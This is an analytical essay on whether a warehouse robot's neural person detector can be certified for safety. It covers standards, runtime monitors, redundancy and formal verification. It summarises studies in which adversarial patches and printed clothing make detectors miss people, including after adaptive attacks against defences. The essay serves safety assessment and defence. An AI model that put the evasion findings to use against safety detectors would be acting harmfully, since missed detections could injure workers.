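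The National Academies conclude that today's machine learning components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use. The statistical assumptions behind these components give too little weight to rare events, and the components are not guaranteed to perform equally well in all the conditions they will meet. This is a narrower claim than saying that no evidence could ever be enough. The Academies think engineers could close the gap by redesigning the components to maintain a verified accuracy throughout their domain. They also note that a warehouse vehicle, unlike a self-driving car, can have a reasonably predictable environment.

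The absolute version of the argument would also rule out too much, because conventional sensors too are trusted on the basis of tests under listed conditions. TÜV's certificate for a Leuze safety sensor system gives a rate of 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 7,300 years. The certificate is valid only if users follow the instructions, particularly on the sensor's position and installation. The rate covers failures of the device, not people whom a working sensor misses. A separate BSI document, *Safety of machinery. Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons*, covers how dependably sensors detect people and defines environmental tests for it. The critics' better point is that physics helps engineers list the conditions that affect an ultrasonic pulse or a laser beam, and nobody has a comparable theory for a trained network.

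### Resting the claim on the architecture

Neural networks and conventional safety devices have very different failure rates. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a Siemens example of an emergency stop whose detection part has about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, or one roughly every 126,000 years. A detector that just meets the 999-in-1,000 claim in the warehouse robot's safety case fails about once every 32 hours of operation.

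Some engineers respond by relying less on the network. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes an architecture that can tolerate a failure without loss of safety as preferable to improving the AI alone. Braband and Schäbe offer a similar solution to the difficulties they describe, in which a simpler conventional system that meets the necessary SIL checks all the AI's dangerous decisions and blocks dangerous reactions. Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes several such designs.

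An input monitor compares each image with the training data and switches to a simple back-up, such as a stop, if the image is too unfamiliar. The warehouse robot could measure brightness and halt in a dark aisle. But according to TR 5469, simple limits are unlikely to find gaps in the training data when the inputs are as complex as images. A bright enough aisle can still contain someone in a posture that the network never learned. More elaborate monitors look for statistical anomalies or signs of an attack, but reliable screening is difficult because small, seemingly random changes can fool a network.

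An output monitor checks the network's results against a fixed boundary or against a model of what is possible. If the detector reports a worker at 1.8 metres and then reports nobody in the next image, the monitor can trigger a stop, because a person can't vanish in a tenth of a second. It must do so while the robot still has room to brake. But if the detector never reports the worker, it outputs an empty list, just as it should for an empty aisle, so the monitor needs another source of information.

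The network's own confidence is a poor substitute, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Fraunhofer IKS, the institute where Kurzidem and colleagues work, has developed a monitor that looks for individual body parts as well as the whole person, so it can find people who are largely hidden. If a monitor is also a network, its developers have to consider whether it is independent enough of the first network to catch that network's mistakes.

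TR 5469 also describes a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, which lets the AI act only within limits that a conventional function enforces. For the warehouse robot, with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the limit could be

0.3*v* + *v*²/3 ≤ *d*

where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *d* the distance in metres to the nearest object of any kind, measured by a conventional sensor. At 1.2 metres the robot may travel at its full 1.5 metres per second, and at half a metre it may travel at about 0.85. If the robot always keeps to this limit, it can stop before it hits a stationary object, whatever the network reports.

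Redundancy means using two or more channels to do the same job. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains and concluded from the available performance data that neural perception without redundancy cannot reach the failure rates of SIL 3. They proposed two independent channels and a voter that decides "to the safe side", reporting an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels disagree for too long, the voter signals an error.

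If each channel misses 1 person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both channels miss 1 in a million. If the second channel misses 10 percent of the people whom the first one misses, perhaps because both tend to miss kneeling workers, both miss 1 in 10,000. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore want a statistical test of independence. That test needs a lot of data. Collecting 1,000 misses from the first channel would take about a million encounters, and if the channels were independent, the second would miss only about one of those 1,000 people.

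TR 5469 suggests making shared errors less likely through diversity in teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware, sensors or types of AI. Even if the channels were fully independent, they would jointly miss a person once in a million encounters, which is about 30 times too often for the warehouse robot. Its maker would do better to use a conventional sensor for one of the channels.

Such sensors are on the market. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair as SIL 2 capable and PL d. The sensor's safety function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone. According to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* (2026), Sick has a PL c certificate for a time-of-flight camera, which measures how long light takes to return. The maker of the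 warehouse robot could base the PL d claim on the ultrasonic sensor and use the camera network in addition.

### If another sensor carries the claim

One reply is that a detector that needs a conventional sensor beside it is not itself certified. The ultrasonic sensor would keep its rating even if the network missed everyone. Engineers who want a safe robot may not mind, but they would have to concede that the robustness evidence does not justify giving the network any integrity level.

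The design also gives up much of what buyers want from a network. Technický týdeník complains that laser barriers stop production for a passing truck or even a drop of water, and Kurzidem and colleagues find that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. TR 5469 acknowledges that if the limits on an AI system are too simple, the machine behaves like the limiter and the AI brings no benefit. If a robot maker let the network override the ultrasonic sensor whenever it identified an object as a pallet, the network would be back in the safety function, because mistaking a crouching worker for a pallet could then cause an injury.

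Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) give a similar warning about cars in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a component "QM", for quality management, if the hazard analysis gives it no integrity level. The Qualcomm team gave this rating to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, because the driver remains responsible. But the perception network can mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one and let the driver switch the feature on. A second analysis, under ISO 21448, found that this could cause severe injuries, so the engineers still had to analyse the network, although the safety claim formally rested on the driver.

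Relying on a conventional sensor is nevertheless the most practical choice for the warehouse robot today. Certified sensors already reach PL d, and it is acceptable for a slow robot to stop for a pallet. The approach is less useful for a car in traffic, which can't stop for every object near its path.

### The four questions on which the views part

Anyone who wants certification to rest on the neural detector itself has to answer the following questions. A maker whose safety claim rests entirely on a conventional sensor can leave them open, unless a monitor or second channel is also a neural network.

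1. **What do perturbation tests show?** Supporters of certification count resistance to noise, blur and small pixel changes as evidence of robustness. It is much less clear whether it helps against a printed patch.
2. **How far do formal proofs reach?** To be useful here, the method has to work on a detector of realistic size and for changes that matter in a warehouse.
3. **Can anyone describe the domain well enough?** A failure rate measured inside a domain is useful only if the description includes whatever affects the detector, and if someone notices when the robot leaves that domain.
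4. **Is deliberate attack in scope?** If a patched vest counts as a security matter, a detector could meet a safety standard without any evidence about patches.

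## Whether perturbation tests say anything about adversarial patches

Much of the robustness evidence that a maker can produce in a laboratory comes from perturbation tests, in which the tester alters images and counts how often the detector still finds the person. An assessor of the warehouse robot would probably accept these tests:

| Test | What the tester does to the image | What this imitates |
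|---|---|---|
| Noise | Changes each pixel by a small random amount | A worn or overheated camera sensor |
| Blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbours | A clouded lens or a fast turn |
| Brightness | Multiplies every pixel by the same factor | A dim aisle |
| Rotation | Tilts the image by a few degrees | A ramp or an uneven floor |
| Occlusion | Covers part of the person with a plain or noisy rectangle | A crate in the way |
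| Generated adversarial examples | Uses software to search for the small change that lowers the person's score most | The worst case within a stated limit |

A pass shows that the detector withstands these alterations, at the tested strengths, on the tested images. This matters because a detector that misses people when the picture tilts by 3 degrees should not be used to guard a robot on a bumpy floor. ISO/IEC 24029-2 treats such alterations as proxies for conditions that can "naturally or adversarially change", so its idea of robustness includes attacks. However, the examples it gives there are all natural, such as a patient lying at a slightly different angle in a scanner. Only the last test in the table uses a change selected because it harms the detector, and that change must be small.

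### Why a small-change test leaves out patches

A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 409,600 pixels and 1,228,800 colour values, each between 0 and 255. A small-change test lets every value move by up to a limit *ε*:

|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *i*

A limit of 4 levels is typical, and few people would notice such a change in a photograph.

A patch on 5 percent of the image alters only 20,480 pixels, or 61,440 colour values, but it can change each value by up to 255 levels, about 64 times the limit. The test therefore doesn't cover the patched image. A detector could find the person in every image within the limit and still miss the same person in a patched vest.

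Raising the limit doesn't solve this. At 128 levels, the permitted images include a plain grey rectangle in which every value is 128. It has nobody in it, so every detector would fail. To cover patches, a tester needs a different set of images, in which a limited number of values may change by any amount.

The occlusion test does draw on the same set of patterns as a patch attack, since a rectangle over 5 percent of the image alters as many values as a patch. But the tester tries only a few of the 256⁶¹⁴⁴⁰ possible patterns, a number with about 148,000 digits. The test therefore shows how the detector performs on arbitrary patterns, not on a patch that an attacker has computed to defeat it.

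If the robot's camera has a 90-degree field of view, a print 40 centimetres square fills 5 percent of the image at about 0.9 metres, but only 1 percent at 2 metres, the distance at which the robot first has to react. A printed shirt and trousers fill several times as much.

### From a cardboard square to a whole outfit

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, presented what they believed was the first attack of this kind on person detection. Their patch was about 40 centimetres square, and its target was YOLOv2, from a widely used family of fast detectors. They pasted the patch digitally onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found. Recall was 100 percent without a patch, 87.14 percent with a square of random noise and 26.46 percent with the most effective patch. (The 100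 percent is true by construction, because the detector's own results on the unaltered photographs served as the correct answers.)

The noise square is in effect an occlusion test. A tester who ran only that test would have reported that the detector still finds 87 percent of people, without learning that a different pattern of the same size cuts this to 26 percent. A printed version of that pattern also worked on video, although Thys and colleagues don't report how often. People had to hold it in the right position, and it did not transfer well to detectors with a completely different design.

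Patches of this sort are now weak. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2019 method against the later YOLOv5 in simulation, and the detector missed the wearer in 12.6 percent of images, about the same as the 12.8 percent for random camouflage. A maker who put only the best-known patch into the test set would get a reassuring result with almost no value as evidence of robustness to patches.

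Newer attacks cover the shirt and trousers. Wang and colleagues designed camouflage that made YOLOv5 miss the wearer in 97.5 percent of simulated images, and the average across several detectors was 86.2 percent. Their tests included YOLO26, a model from 2026. In the simulation, the miss rate stayed above 95 percent from every horizontal direction they tried, but it fell from 95.9 percent at 3 metres to 60.8 percent at 9 metres. When people wore the printed clothes, the miss rate was above 90 percent at most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

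Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, mounted a surveillance camera 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, and also filmed people walking between 5 and 30 metres away. YOLOv5 found people in plain clothes nearly every time, but its score for the person fell below 0.5 in 392 of 525 real images of people in the patterned clothes. It found the wearers in 9 percent of images when they stood, 16 percent when they ran and 36 percent when they walked.

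Adding a thermal camera does not necessarily protect a detector from adversarial clothing. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made clothes that evade detectors that use both visible and thermal images. They filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors, from every side and at 2 to 15 metres, producing 5,220 pairs of images. The miss rate ranged from 61 to 79 percent across detectors and averaged 71.0 percent.

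### What these figures mean for the robot

The robot collides with someone only if it misses them in six consecutive images. With Huang and colleagues' figures, the chance of six misses in a row would be about 58 percent for a person standing still and 7 percent for someone walking, if misses in successive images were independent. The actual chance is probably higher, because the pattern stays in view. In a simulated street scene, the same clothes made YOLOv2 miss a person for a median of about 11 consecutive images, and for as many as 29. Whether that is long enough for a collision depends on the scene's frame rate. At 25 images a second, 11 images would last less than half a second, and the robot would take only four or five images in that time, fewer than the six needed for a collision.

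Some of the published misses would not have mattered to the robot. Most of these studies also count a miss when the detector reports the person but draws a box that overlaps too little with the true one, and a robot might stop for such a box anyway. In Huang and colleagues' physical test, the average score fell from 84 percent to 39 percent, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch more wearers but also cause more false stops.

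The distances are another uncertainty. The shortest distance in Zhu and colleagues' physical test was 2 metres, but the robot has to detect a person between 2 and 1.25 metres away. The attacks generally get stronger as the wearer comes closer, although Huang and colleagues found that two of their five detectors were more reliable at close range. At 1.3 metres, a camera mounted low on a robot might see mainly trousers, and the figures don't show how well patterned trousers would work at that distance and angle.

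A further reply is that attackers won't know which detector the robot uses, and sometimes this helps a great deal. Clothes that Huang and colleagues designed against YOLOv2 barely affected the much newer YOLOv12, which still found 92 percent of people in simulation. But a pattern that Wang and colleagues designed against YOLOv8 made YOLO26 miss 63 percent. Zhu and colleagues designed one pattern against several detectors together, and in simulation four other detectors missed between 76 and 99 percent of wearers. Many developers start from the same public networks, so a maker shouldn't count on the attacker guessing wrong.

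### Adversarial training, and clothes made to beat it

ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists both adversarial training and adversarial example tests, and a maker who used both might expect them to cover adversarial patches. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the car supplier Bosch, also names adversarial training as a remedy, along with combining several sensors.

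*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of this reply. One of its detectors had been adversarially trained with a limit of 4 levels, the same limit as in the small-change test above. Two people in printed clothes turned in a circle in front of the camera, and the researchers counted the images in which the detector missed them.

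| Clothes designed against | Misses by the ordinary detector | Misses by the adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary detector | 96.09% | 5.47% |
| The adversarially trained detector | 67.97% | 76.56% |
| Both of these, and a third with another defence | 96.09% | 64.84% |

In the first row, training against tiny changes also protected the detector against a large, garish pattern, which there was no reason to expect from the arithmetic. This helps the maker's case, because it suggests that robustness to small changes has some relevance to patches. But the pattern was designed to fool a different detector. When its designers made clothes to fool the trained detector, that detector's miss rate rose from about 1 image in 18 to 3 in 4.

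An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. A test without adaptive attacks measures how well a defence works against attackers who don't know about it. A fixed library of adversarial examples has the same weakness, though a certifier might like it because every maker would face the same test. Makers could train on the library, and attackers could design around the resulting defences.

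The outfit in the last row also beat eight other defences, most of which try to find the pattern in the image or suppress its effect. The miss rate ranged from 64.84 percent, with adversarial training, to 98.44 percent. When the wearer faced the camera, the miss rate was above 80 percent with every defence.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a somewhat more hopeful result. It compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Adaptive attacks got past many defences, but a few held up fairly well, notably PAD, which uses a large second network to find and remove patches. However, PAD is poorly suited to the robot's protective stop because it needs about 30 seconds per image and can erase a person from the image. With printed patches in front of a real camera, it tended to mistake people for patches, which led the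 detector to wrong results.

The two studies' results differ on Jedi, a defence that looks for areas of unusually complex detail. Zheng and colleagues count it among the defences that resist adaptive attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' physical test, the detector with Jedi missed the person wearing the outfit in 87.5 percent of images, even though the designers had not used Jedi when making the pattern. Size may explain part of the difference, since Zheng and colleagues tested patches and Zhang and colleagues tested whole outfits.

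The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 cites cases in which well-known defences failed. It also describes testing defences that alter the image before it reaches the network against attacks that remain effective when the image changes. An assessor could use this passage to ask for adaptive tests, but the passage doesn't set a patch size or a pass mark.

As for Bosch's other remedy, Zhu and colleagues' results show that adding a second camera is not enough if a network interprets both images and the attacker has planned for both. A printed pattern should affect a sensor that measures distance by sound much less, and the robot's ultrasonic sensor, which works this way, could be the basis for its PL d claim.

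### Whether an ordinary shirt could do the same

Many safety engineers would reply that someone has to search for a patch deliberately, and that one will not arise by chance. If so, the robot needs protection against sabotage but not against what its workers happen to wear. The control groups in these experiments mostly support this reply. In Zhu and colleagues' physical test, the detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in 9 to 20 percent of images and people in random patterns in 9 to 22 percent. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, YOLOv2's miss rate was 13 to 17 percent for plain white, plain grey and random patterns, and 90 percent for the designed pattern.

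One result is weak evidence to the contrary. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, detection of people in random camouflage failed in 49 percent of images from one side, compared with 24 percent from the front. They give no figure for plain clothes from the same side, so the angle may have caused the difference rather than the camouflage. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect in their physical test, which makes this explanation more likely.

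These comparisons involve a handful of outfits, far too few for a safety function. At the lenient end of PL d, the robot is allowed to fail about once in 31 million encounters. If one garment in 100,000 hid its wearer, and people wore all garments equally often, the robot would fail about 300 times as often as allowed. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one garment in 100,000 does this would require testing about 300,000 garments without a failure. Uniforms add to the risk, because if the pattern on a company's new jacket hid its wearer, the robot would miss everyone on the shift.

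Equipment is harder to judge. According to the Indian edition of TR 5469, hardware failures or noise already in an image can noticeably shift a network's output, although the same clause describes these networks as generally robust against noise. The clause gives no rate for either. A printed pattern on a crate or trolley in front of a worker might also matter, but the experiments concern patterns on people.

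The controls also show that ordinary misses are common, with a miss rate of 9 to 20 percent for people in normal clothes. Those tests used distances of up to 15 metres and a fairly strict threshold, so they don't give the robot's miss rate at 2 metres. But in a warehouse with no saboteurs, ordinary misses deserve more of the maker's attention than accidental patches do.

### What a standard would have to specify

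None of the four documents contains a patch test that a detector could pass or fail. Someone drafting such a test would have to specify at least the points below. The values in the right-hand column are invented to show what a requirement for the warehouse robot might look like.

| Point to settle | Why it matters | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Zhang and colleagues found that one defence stopped helping when the patch's sides were 1.5 times as long | A fully printed shirt and trousers |
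| Position and number | Thys and colleagues' patch worked less well off-centre | Any position on the clothes, any number of patterns |
| Distance, angle and movement | Huang and colleagues' detector found 9 percent of standing wearers and 36 percent of walking ones | From 2 metres to 1.25 metres, from all sides, standing, walking and kneeling |
| Attacker's knowledge | It changed the miss rate in Zhang and colleagues' test from 5 to 77 percent | Full access to the detector and its defences |
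| Attacker's effort | A longer search may find a better pattern | An independent team with three months |
| Definition of failure | Single missed images do not cause a collision | No report of the person by 1.25 metres |
| Pass mark | Without one, any result complies | No failures in 300 encounters with the most effective outfit |

A test for a protective stop should count missed people as failures. Some developers instead judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches, but Zheng and colleagues found that the defence that located patches best was not the one that protected people best.

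The pass mark should apply to the worst pattern, because an attacker needs only one. Zheng and colleagues report that with the defence PAD, average precision, a score that combines misses and false alarms, had a mean of 76 percent across all patches and detectors but was 41 percent in the worst case. For NutNet, the best defence overall, the figures were 77 and 56 percent.

Going by the published results, a detector that relies on cameras alone would very probably fail the test in the table today. The 300 encounters would support only the claim that the robot misses fewer than about 1 percent of people wearing that particular outfit. A pass would mean that a capable team with full access had failed to find a better outfit in three months. The maker would need a proof to claim that no such outfit exists.

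## Whether formal proofs reach a working person detector

A formal proof covers every image in a stated set, whereas tests and attacks try only some of the images that might defeat a detector. Researchers can now prove useful statements about small detectors and slight changes to an image, and about patches that leave enough of the person visible. These proofs are still far from covering a full-size detector when someone wears a printed outfit.

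### The property to prove

Take a test image *x* in which an annotator has drawn a box *b*₀ around a worker, and let every colour value change by at most *ε*. The detector has the desired stability property if, for every image *x′* in that set, at least one candidate box *i* satisfies

*sᵢ*(*x′*) ≥ *τ* and IoU(*bᵢ*(*x′*), *b*₀) ≥ *κ*

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap, and *κ* is the smallest acceptable value, often 0.5. The robot needs this second condition if it uses the box to estimate distance, because a badly placed box could make a nearby worker seem far away.

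A classifier gives the whole image one label, so a verifier only has to show that the correct label keeps the highest score. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof about a detector must also account for a varying number of boxes, their positions and the processing that follows.

Even a very small detector may output 845 candidate boxes for an image. The property requires only one good box in each altered image, and it can be a different box each time. When a box centred on the worker's legs falls below the threshold, one centred on the chest may still be above it. A verifier that examines each box separately could then fail to prove a property that holds.

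The overlap is also hard to bound tightly. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a verifier has shown that each edge of the predicted box stays within 10 pixels of the true edge. In the worst case, the predicted box is too small on all four sides, and the overlap is (80 × 180) / (100 × 200) = 0.72. A cruder method bounds the shared area and the total area separately. The shared area is at least 14,400 pixels and the predicted box covers at most 26,400, so the total area is at most 20,000 + 26,400 − 14,400 = 32,000, and the overlap is at least 0.45. This bound is loose because no box has both the smallest shared area and the largest size. As a result, the cruder method cannot show that the overlap reaches *κ* = 0.5, although it is never below 0.72.

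*VerifIoU* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) compared these two kinds of calculation on a network that detects runways in aircraft camera images, and found the tighter one better overall. It dealt with only a single box and left suppressing duplicate boxes to future work.

Detectors usually produce several boxes for one person. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. A tiny change in the scores can decide which box survives, so a proof about the network's scores does not by itself cover the final list of boxes. The warehouse robot can avoid this problem by applying its stopping rule to all the candidate boxes before suppression, since it should stop whether a worker has one box or two.

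### How a verifier works

Most networks consist of weighted sums followed by a simple function such as max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A toy network with two inputs shows how a verifier handles them:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)

score = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.2

Suppose *x*₁ can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, *x*₂ can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and the threshold is 0. The verifier has to determine whether the score can fall below 0.

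Abstract interpretation replaces the single image with a description of the whole set and carries that description through the network. The simplest description is an interval for each number:

1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is lowest at 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and highest at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. It is never negative, so *h*₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5].
2. *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does *h*₂.
3. The score is at least 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1 and at most 0.5 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

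The interval [−0.1, 0.7] includes values below the threshold, so the result is inconclusive. The true minimum is 0.1. Neither sum is negative, so the score simplifies to 0.7 − 2*x*₂, which is lowest when *x*₂ is 0.3. The interval's lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 0.4, with the highest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 0.6, and *x*₁ cannot be both.

A more precise verifier carries formulas instead of bare numbers. For each quantity it keeps one linear formula that the quantity never falls below and another that it never exceeds. In the toy network these formulas are exact, *x*₁ cancels out, and the verifier proves that the score is at least 0.1. When *z* can be negative or positive, between *l* and *u*, no straight line matches max(0, *z*), so the verifier encloses it between two:

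*αz* ≤ max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*), with *α* between 0 and 1

Every such approximation loses some precision, and the losses accumulate from layer to layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the trade-off between speed and precision. Intervals are the fastest method and the least precise. DeepPoly uses linear formulas, and α-CROWN also adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds, which takes longer.

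If the answer is still inconclusive, the verifier can divide the problem and examine each part, which is called branch and bound. Splitting the range of *x*₁ in half raises the interval method's lower bound from −0.1 to 0 in both halves, which is just enough for a proof. Splitting *x*₂ doesn't work, because the upper half still gives −0.1. Choosing the right split therefore saves a lot of time. Halving the range of every colour value in an image of 52 by 52 pixels would produce 2⁸¹¹² parts, so for images, verifiers usually split on whether a particular *z* inside the network is positive or negative.

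Solvers carry out that division in full, treating each max(0, *z*) as two cases and searching for an input that brings the score below the threshold. If they rule out every combination of cases, the property holds. The toy network has at most four combinations, but the number can double with each additional unit. *ROSAR* (2024), which concerns detecting objects in sonar images, notes that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time as networks grow. It describes formal verification of detectors such as YOLOX as infeasible in most cases and tests them with attacks instead.

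### What the tools can prove now

The best public measure of progress is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers, and the proposer of each benchmark set a time limit for every case. The table shows results on some of the benchmarks for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

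| Task | Input | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects with a shrunken YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 pixels | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognising objects while the camera moves slightly | 32 × 56 pixels | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs with simplified networks | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
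| Classifying photographs with VGG-16 | 224 × 224 pixels | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A benchmark from Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million values | 1 hour | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 5 numbers | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |

The detection benchmark is the closest to the warehouse robot. It requires proof that the detector still outputs at least one box for the same object with a score above the threshold. This is nearly the robot's stopping rule, although the benchmark's description includes no minimum overlap. Proving 66 of 72 cases is impressive, and it depends on branch and bound. A deliberately simple tool that uses only linear bounds, without splitting, proved 8.

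But the proposers had replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and trained it to resist small changes. The images have about 1/150 as many pixels as a 640 by 640 image. If the robot's camera has a 90-degree field of view, a worker half a metre wide and 2 metres away would be only six or seven pixels across. The competition report doesn't give the size of the changes in this benchmark, so the 66 proofs can't be compared with the 4-level limit typical of small-change tests.

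Proofs can be hard to obtain for reasons other than the number of parameters. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 cases, which ranged from changing one pixel to changing every pixel. The traffic-sign networks have fewer than 2 million, yet no tool proved any case with changes of 1 to 15 levels. In the Collins Aerospace benchmark, whose input is about as large as an ordinary detector's, the tools found a counterexample in every case. A counterexample requires only one bad image, so it is often much easier to find than a proof.

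The changes covered by a formal proof can be very small. In the camera-movement benchmark, the camera typically shifts by a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. The warehouse robot moves 15 centimetres between images, which is 15,000 times the benchmark's typical shift.

Developers can make proofs easier by training the network for them, but this lowers accuracy. The competition report gives results for networks that sort photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. A network trained for changes of up to 2 levels per colour value classified 83.5 percent correctly, and the winning tool proved that 66.0 percent stayed correct under any such change. A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. The tool had nearly 17 minutes per image. A wider version of the 2-level network was slightly more accurate,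 but the tool proved fewer images, partly because it ran out of time on 14 percent of them instead of 7 percent.

Lébé and colleagues tried another way of building in robustness, which limits how fast the network's output can change. If

|*s*(*x′*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ *L* · ‖*x′* − *x*‖

with *L* = 1, and a worker's score exceeds the threshold by 0.2, then no change smaller than 0.2 can cause a miss. They built most of a detector from layers with such a limit and attacked it. On street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, an attack that tries to make objects vanish cut an ordinary detector's mean average precision from 79.8 to 32.7 percent, but the limited detector's only from 76.8 to 75.9. The attack was tiny, equivalent to about a seventh of a brightness level if spread evenly over the image. On a more varied dataset, the limit reduced precision on unaltered images from 78.7 to 56.6 percent.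 Lébé and colleagues provide no proof, and they left the part of the network that positions the boxes without a limit.

An assessor would also have to trust the verifier. When tools disagreed in the competition, the one claiming a counterexample had to produce it, so a false proof could pass if nobody found a counterexample. On one benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so the results can't show whether all of ACT's proofs are correct. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program could check. It would be reasonable to demand this now for a safety function. It would also make it less important who or what wrote the verifier. The AI coding tool Claude Code largely wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months,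 and Vibecheck had no incorrect results.

### Proofs about larger detectors

Published work on detectors has mostly simplified the problem. According to Lébé and colleagues, Nirala and Sarkar (2025) trained a modified YOLOv2 with interval bounds and proved properties of it on runway images of 128 by 128 pixels. These images are larger than the competition's, but a runway is a single object of predictable shape, whereas a person detector may have to find several workers among shelves.

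Verification is also harder when the position must be precise. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) applied formal verification to networks that locate particular points on an object while another object hides part of the image. The verifier proved 199 of 200 cases with the loosest limit on position error, but only 10 of 97 with the tightest, although testing suggested that 86 of those 97 met the limit. Its approximations were too coarse to settle most of the rest. A robot that only needs to know that someone is within 2 metres can tolerate a fairly loose box, so its detector should be easier to verify than one that must locate people precisely.

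Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) address the whole detector in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* by accepting a weaker guarantee. They estimate the range of the network's outputs when the image changes at random in a stated way, formally verify that removing duplicate detections doesn't lose the object within those ranges, and then refine the ranges to reduce approximation. They report that this works for YOLO models of practical size.

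The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. It suits sensor noise, which is random, and a robot maker could use it for that today. It is much less useful against an attacker, who doesn't pick patterns at random. A pattern that defeats the detector may be so rare among random changes that it has almost no effect on the probability.

### Masking the patch

A different line of work changes the detector so that a proof about patches becomes possible. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) hides parts of the image, on the principle that a patch can't influence a picture from which it is missing:

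1. The system draws several vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line it makes two copies, one with each side blacked out.
2. An ordinary detector examines every copy. Whatever the patch shows, some copies no longer contain it, and the detector may still recognise the person from what remains.
3. The system combines the boxes from all the copies and removes duplicates in a way that an attacker can't use to delete the person.

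To find out whether the guarantee covers a particular person in a test image, the developer checks every patch position in the stated set. If, for each position, at least one copy excludes the patch and still leads to a detection, no pattern of that size can hide the person. The argument doesn't depend on what the pattern looks like, so it also holds against an attacker who knows the defence, which none of the empirical defences against adversarial clothing can guarantee.

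*DetectorGuard* (2021) adds a second component that looks for signs of any object and is designed to limit how much a patch can influence it. If this component finds an object where the main detector reports nothing, the system raises an alert. The system is guaranteed to either detect the people the proof covers or raise an alert. Either can trigger a protective stop, so for the robot an alert is as good as a detection. The addition reduced the detector's performance on unpatched images by under 1 percent. An attacker could still cause needless stops by provoking alerts.

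Both guarantees depend on how much of the person the patch leaves visible. A 20-centimetre square on a worker's chest leaves the head, arms and legs visible to the detector. If the pattern covers the shirt and trousers, the copies that exclude the pattern also exclude nearly all of the worker.

A better algorithm cannot remove this limit entirely. At 2 metres, a worker fills roughly 5 percent of the robot's image. If the stated set lets an attacker put any colours on an area that size, it includes a picture of the empty aisle behind the worker, and the property is false. A maker who wants a proof about whole outfits would have to restrict the set, for example to patterns that a fabric printer can produce, as the camera sees them under warehouse lighting, with the face and hands uncovered. Nobody can yet define such a set exactly.

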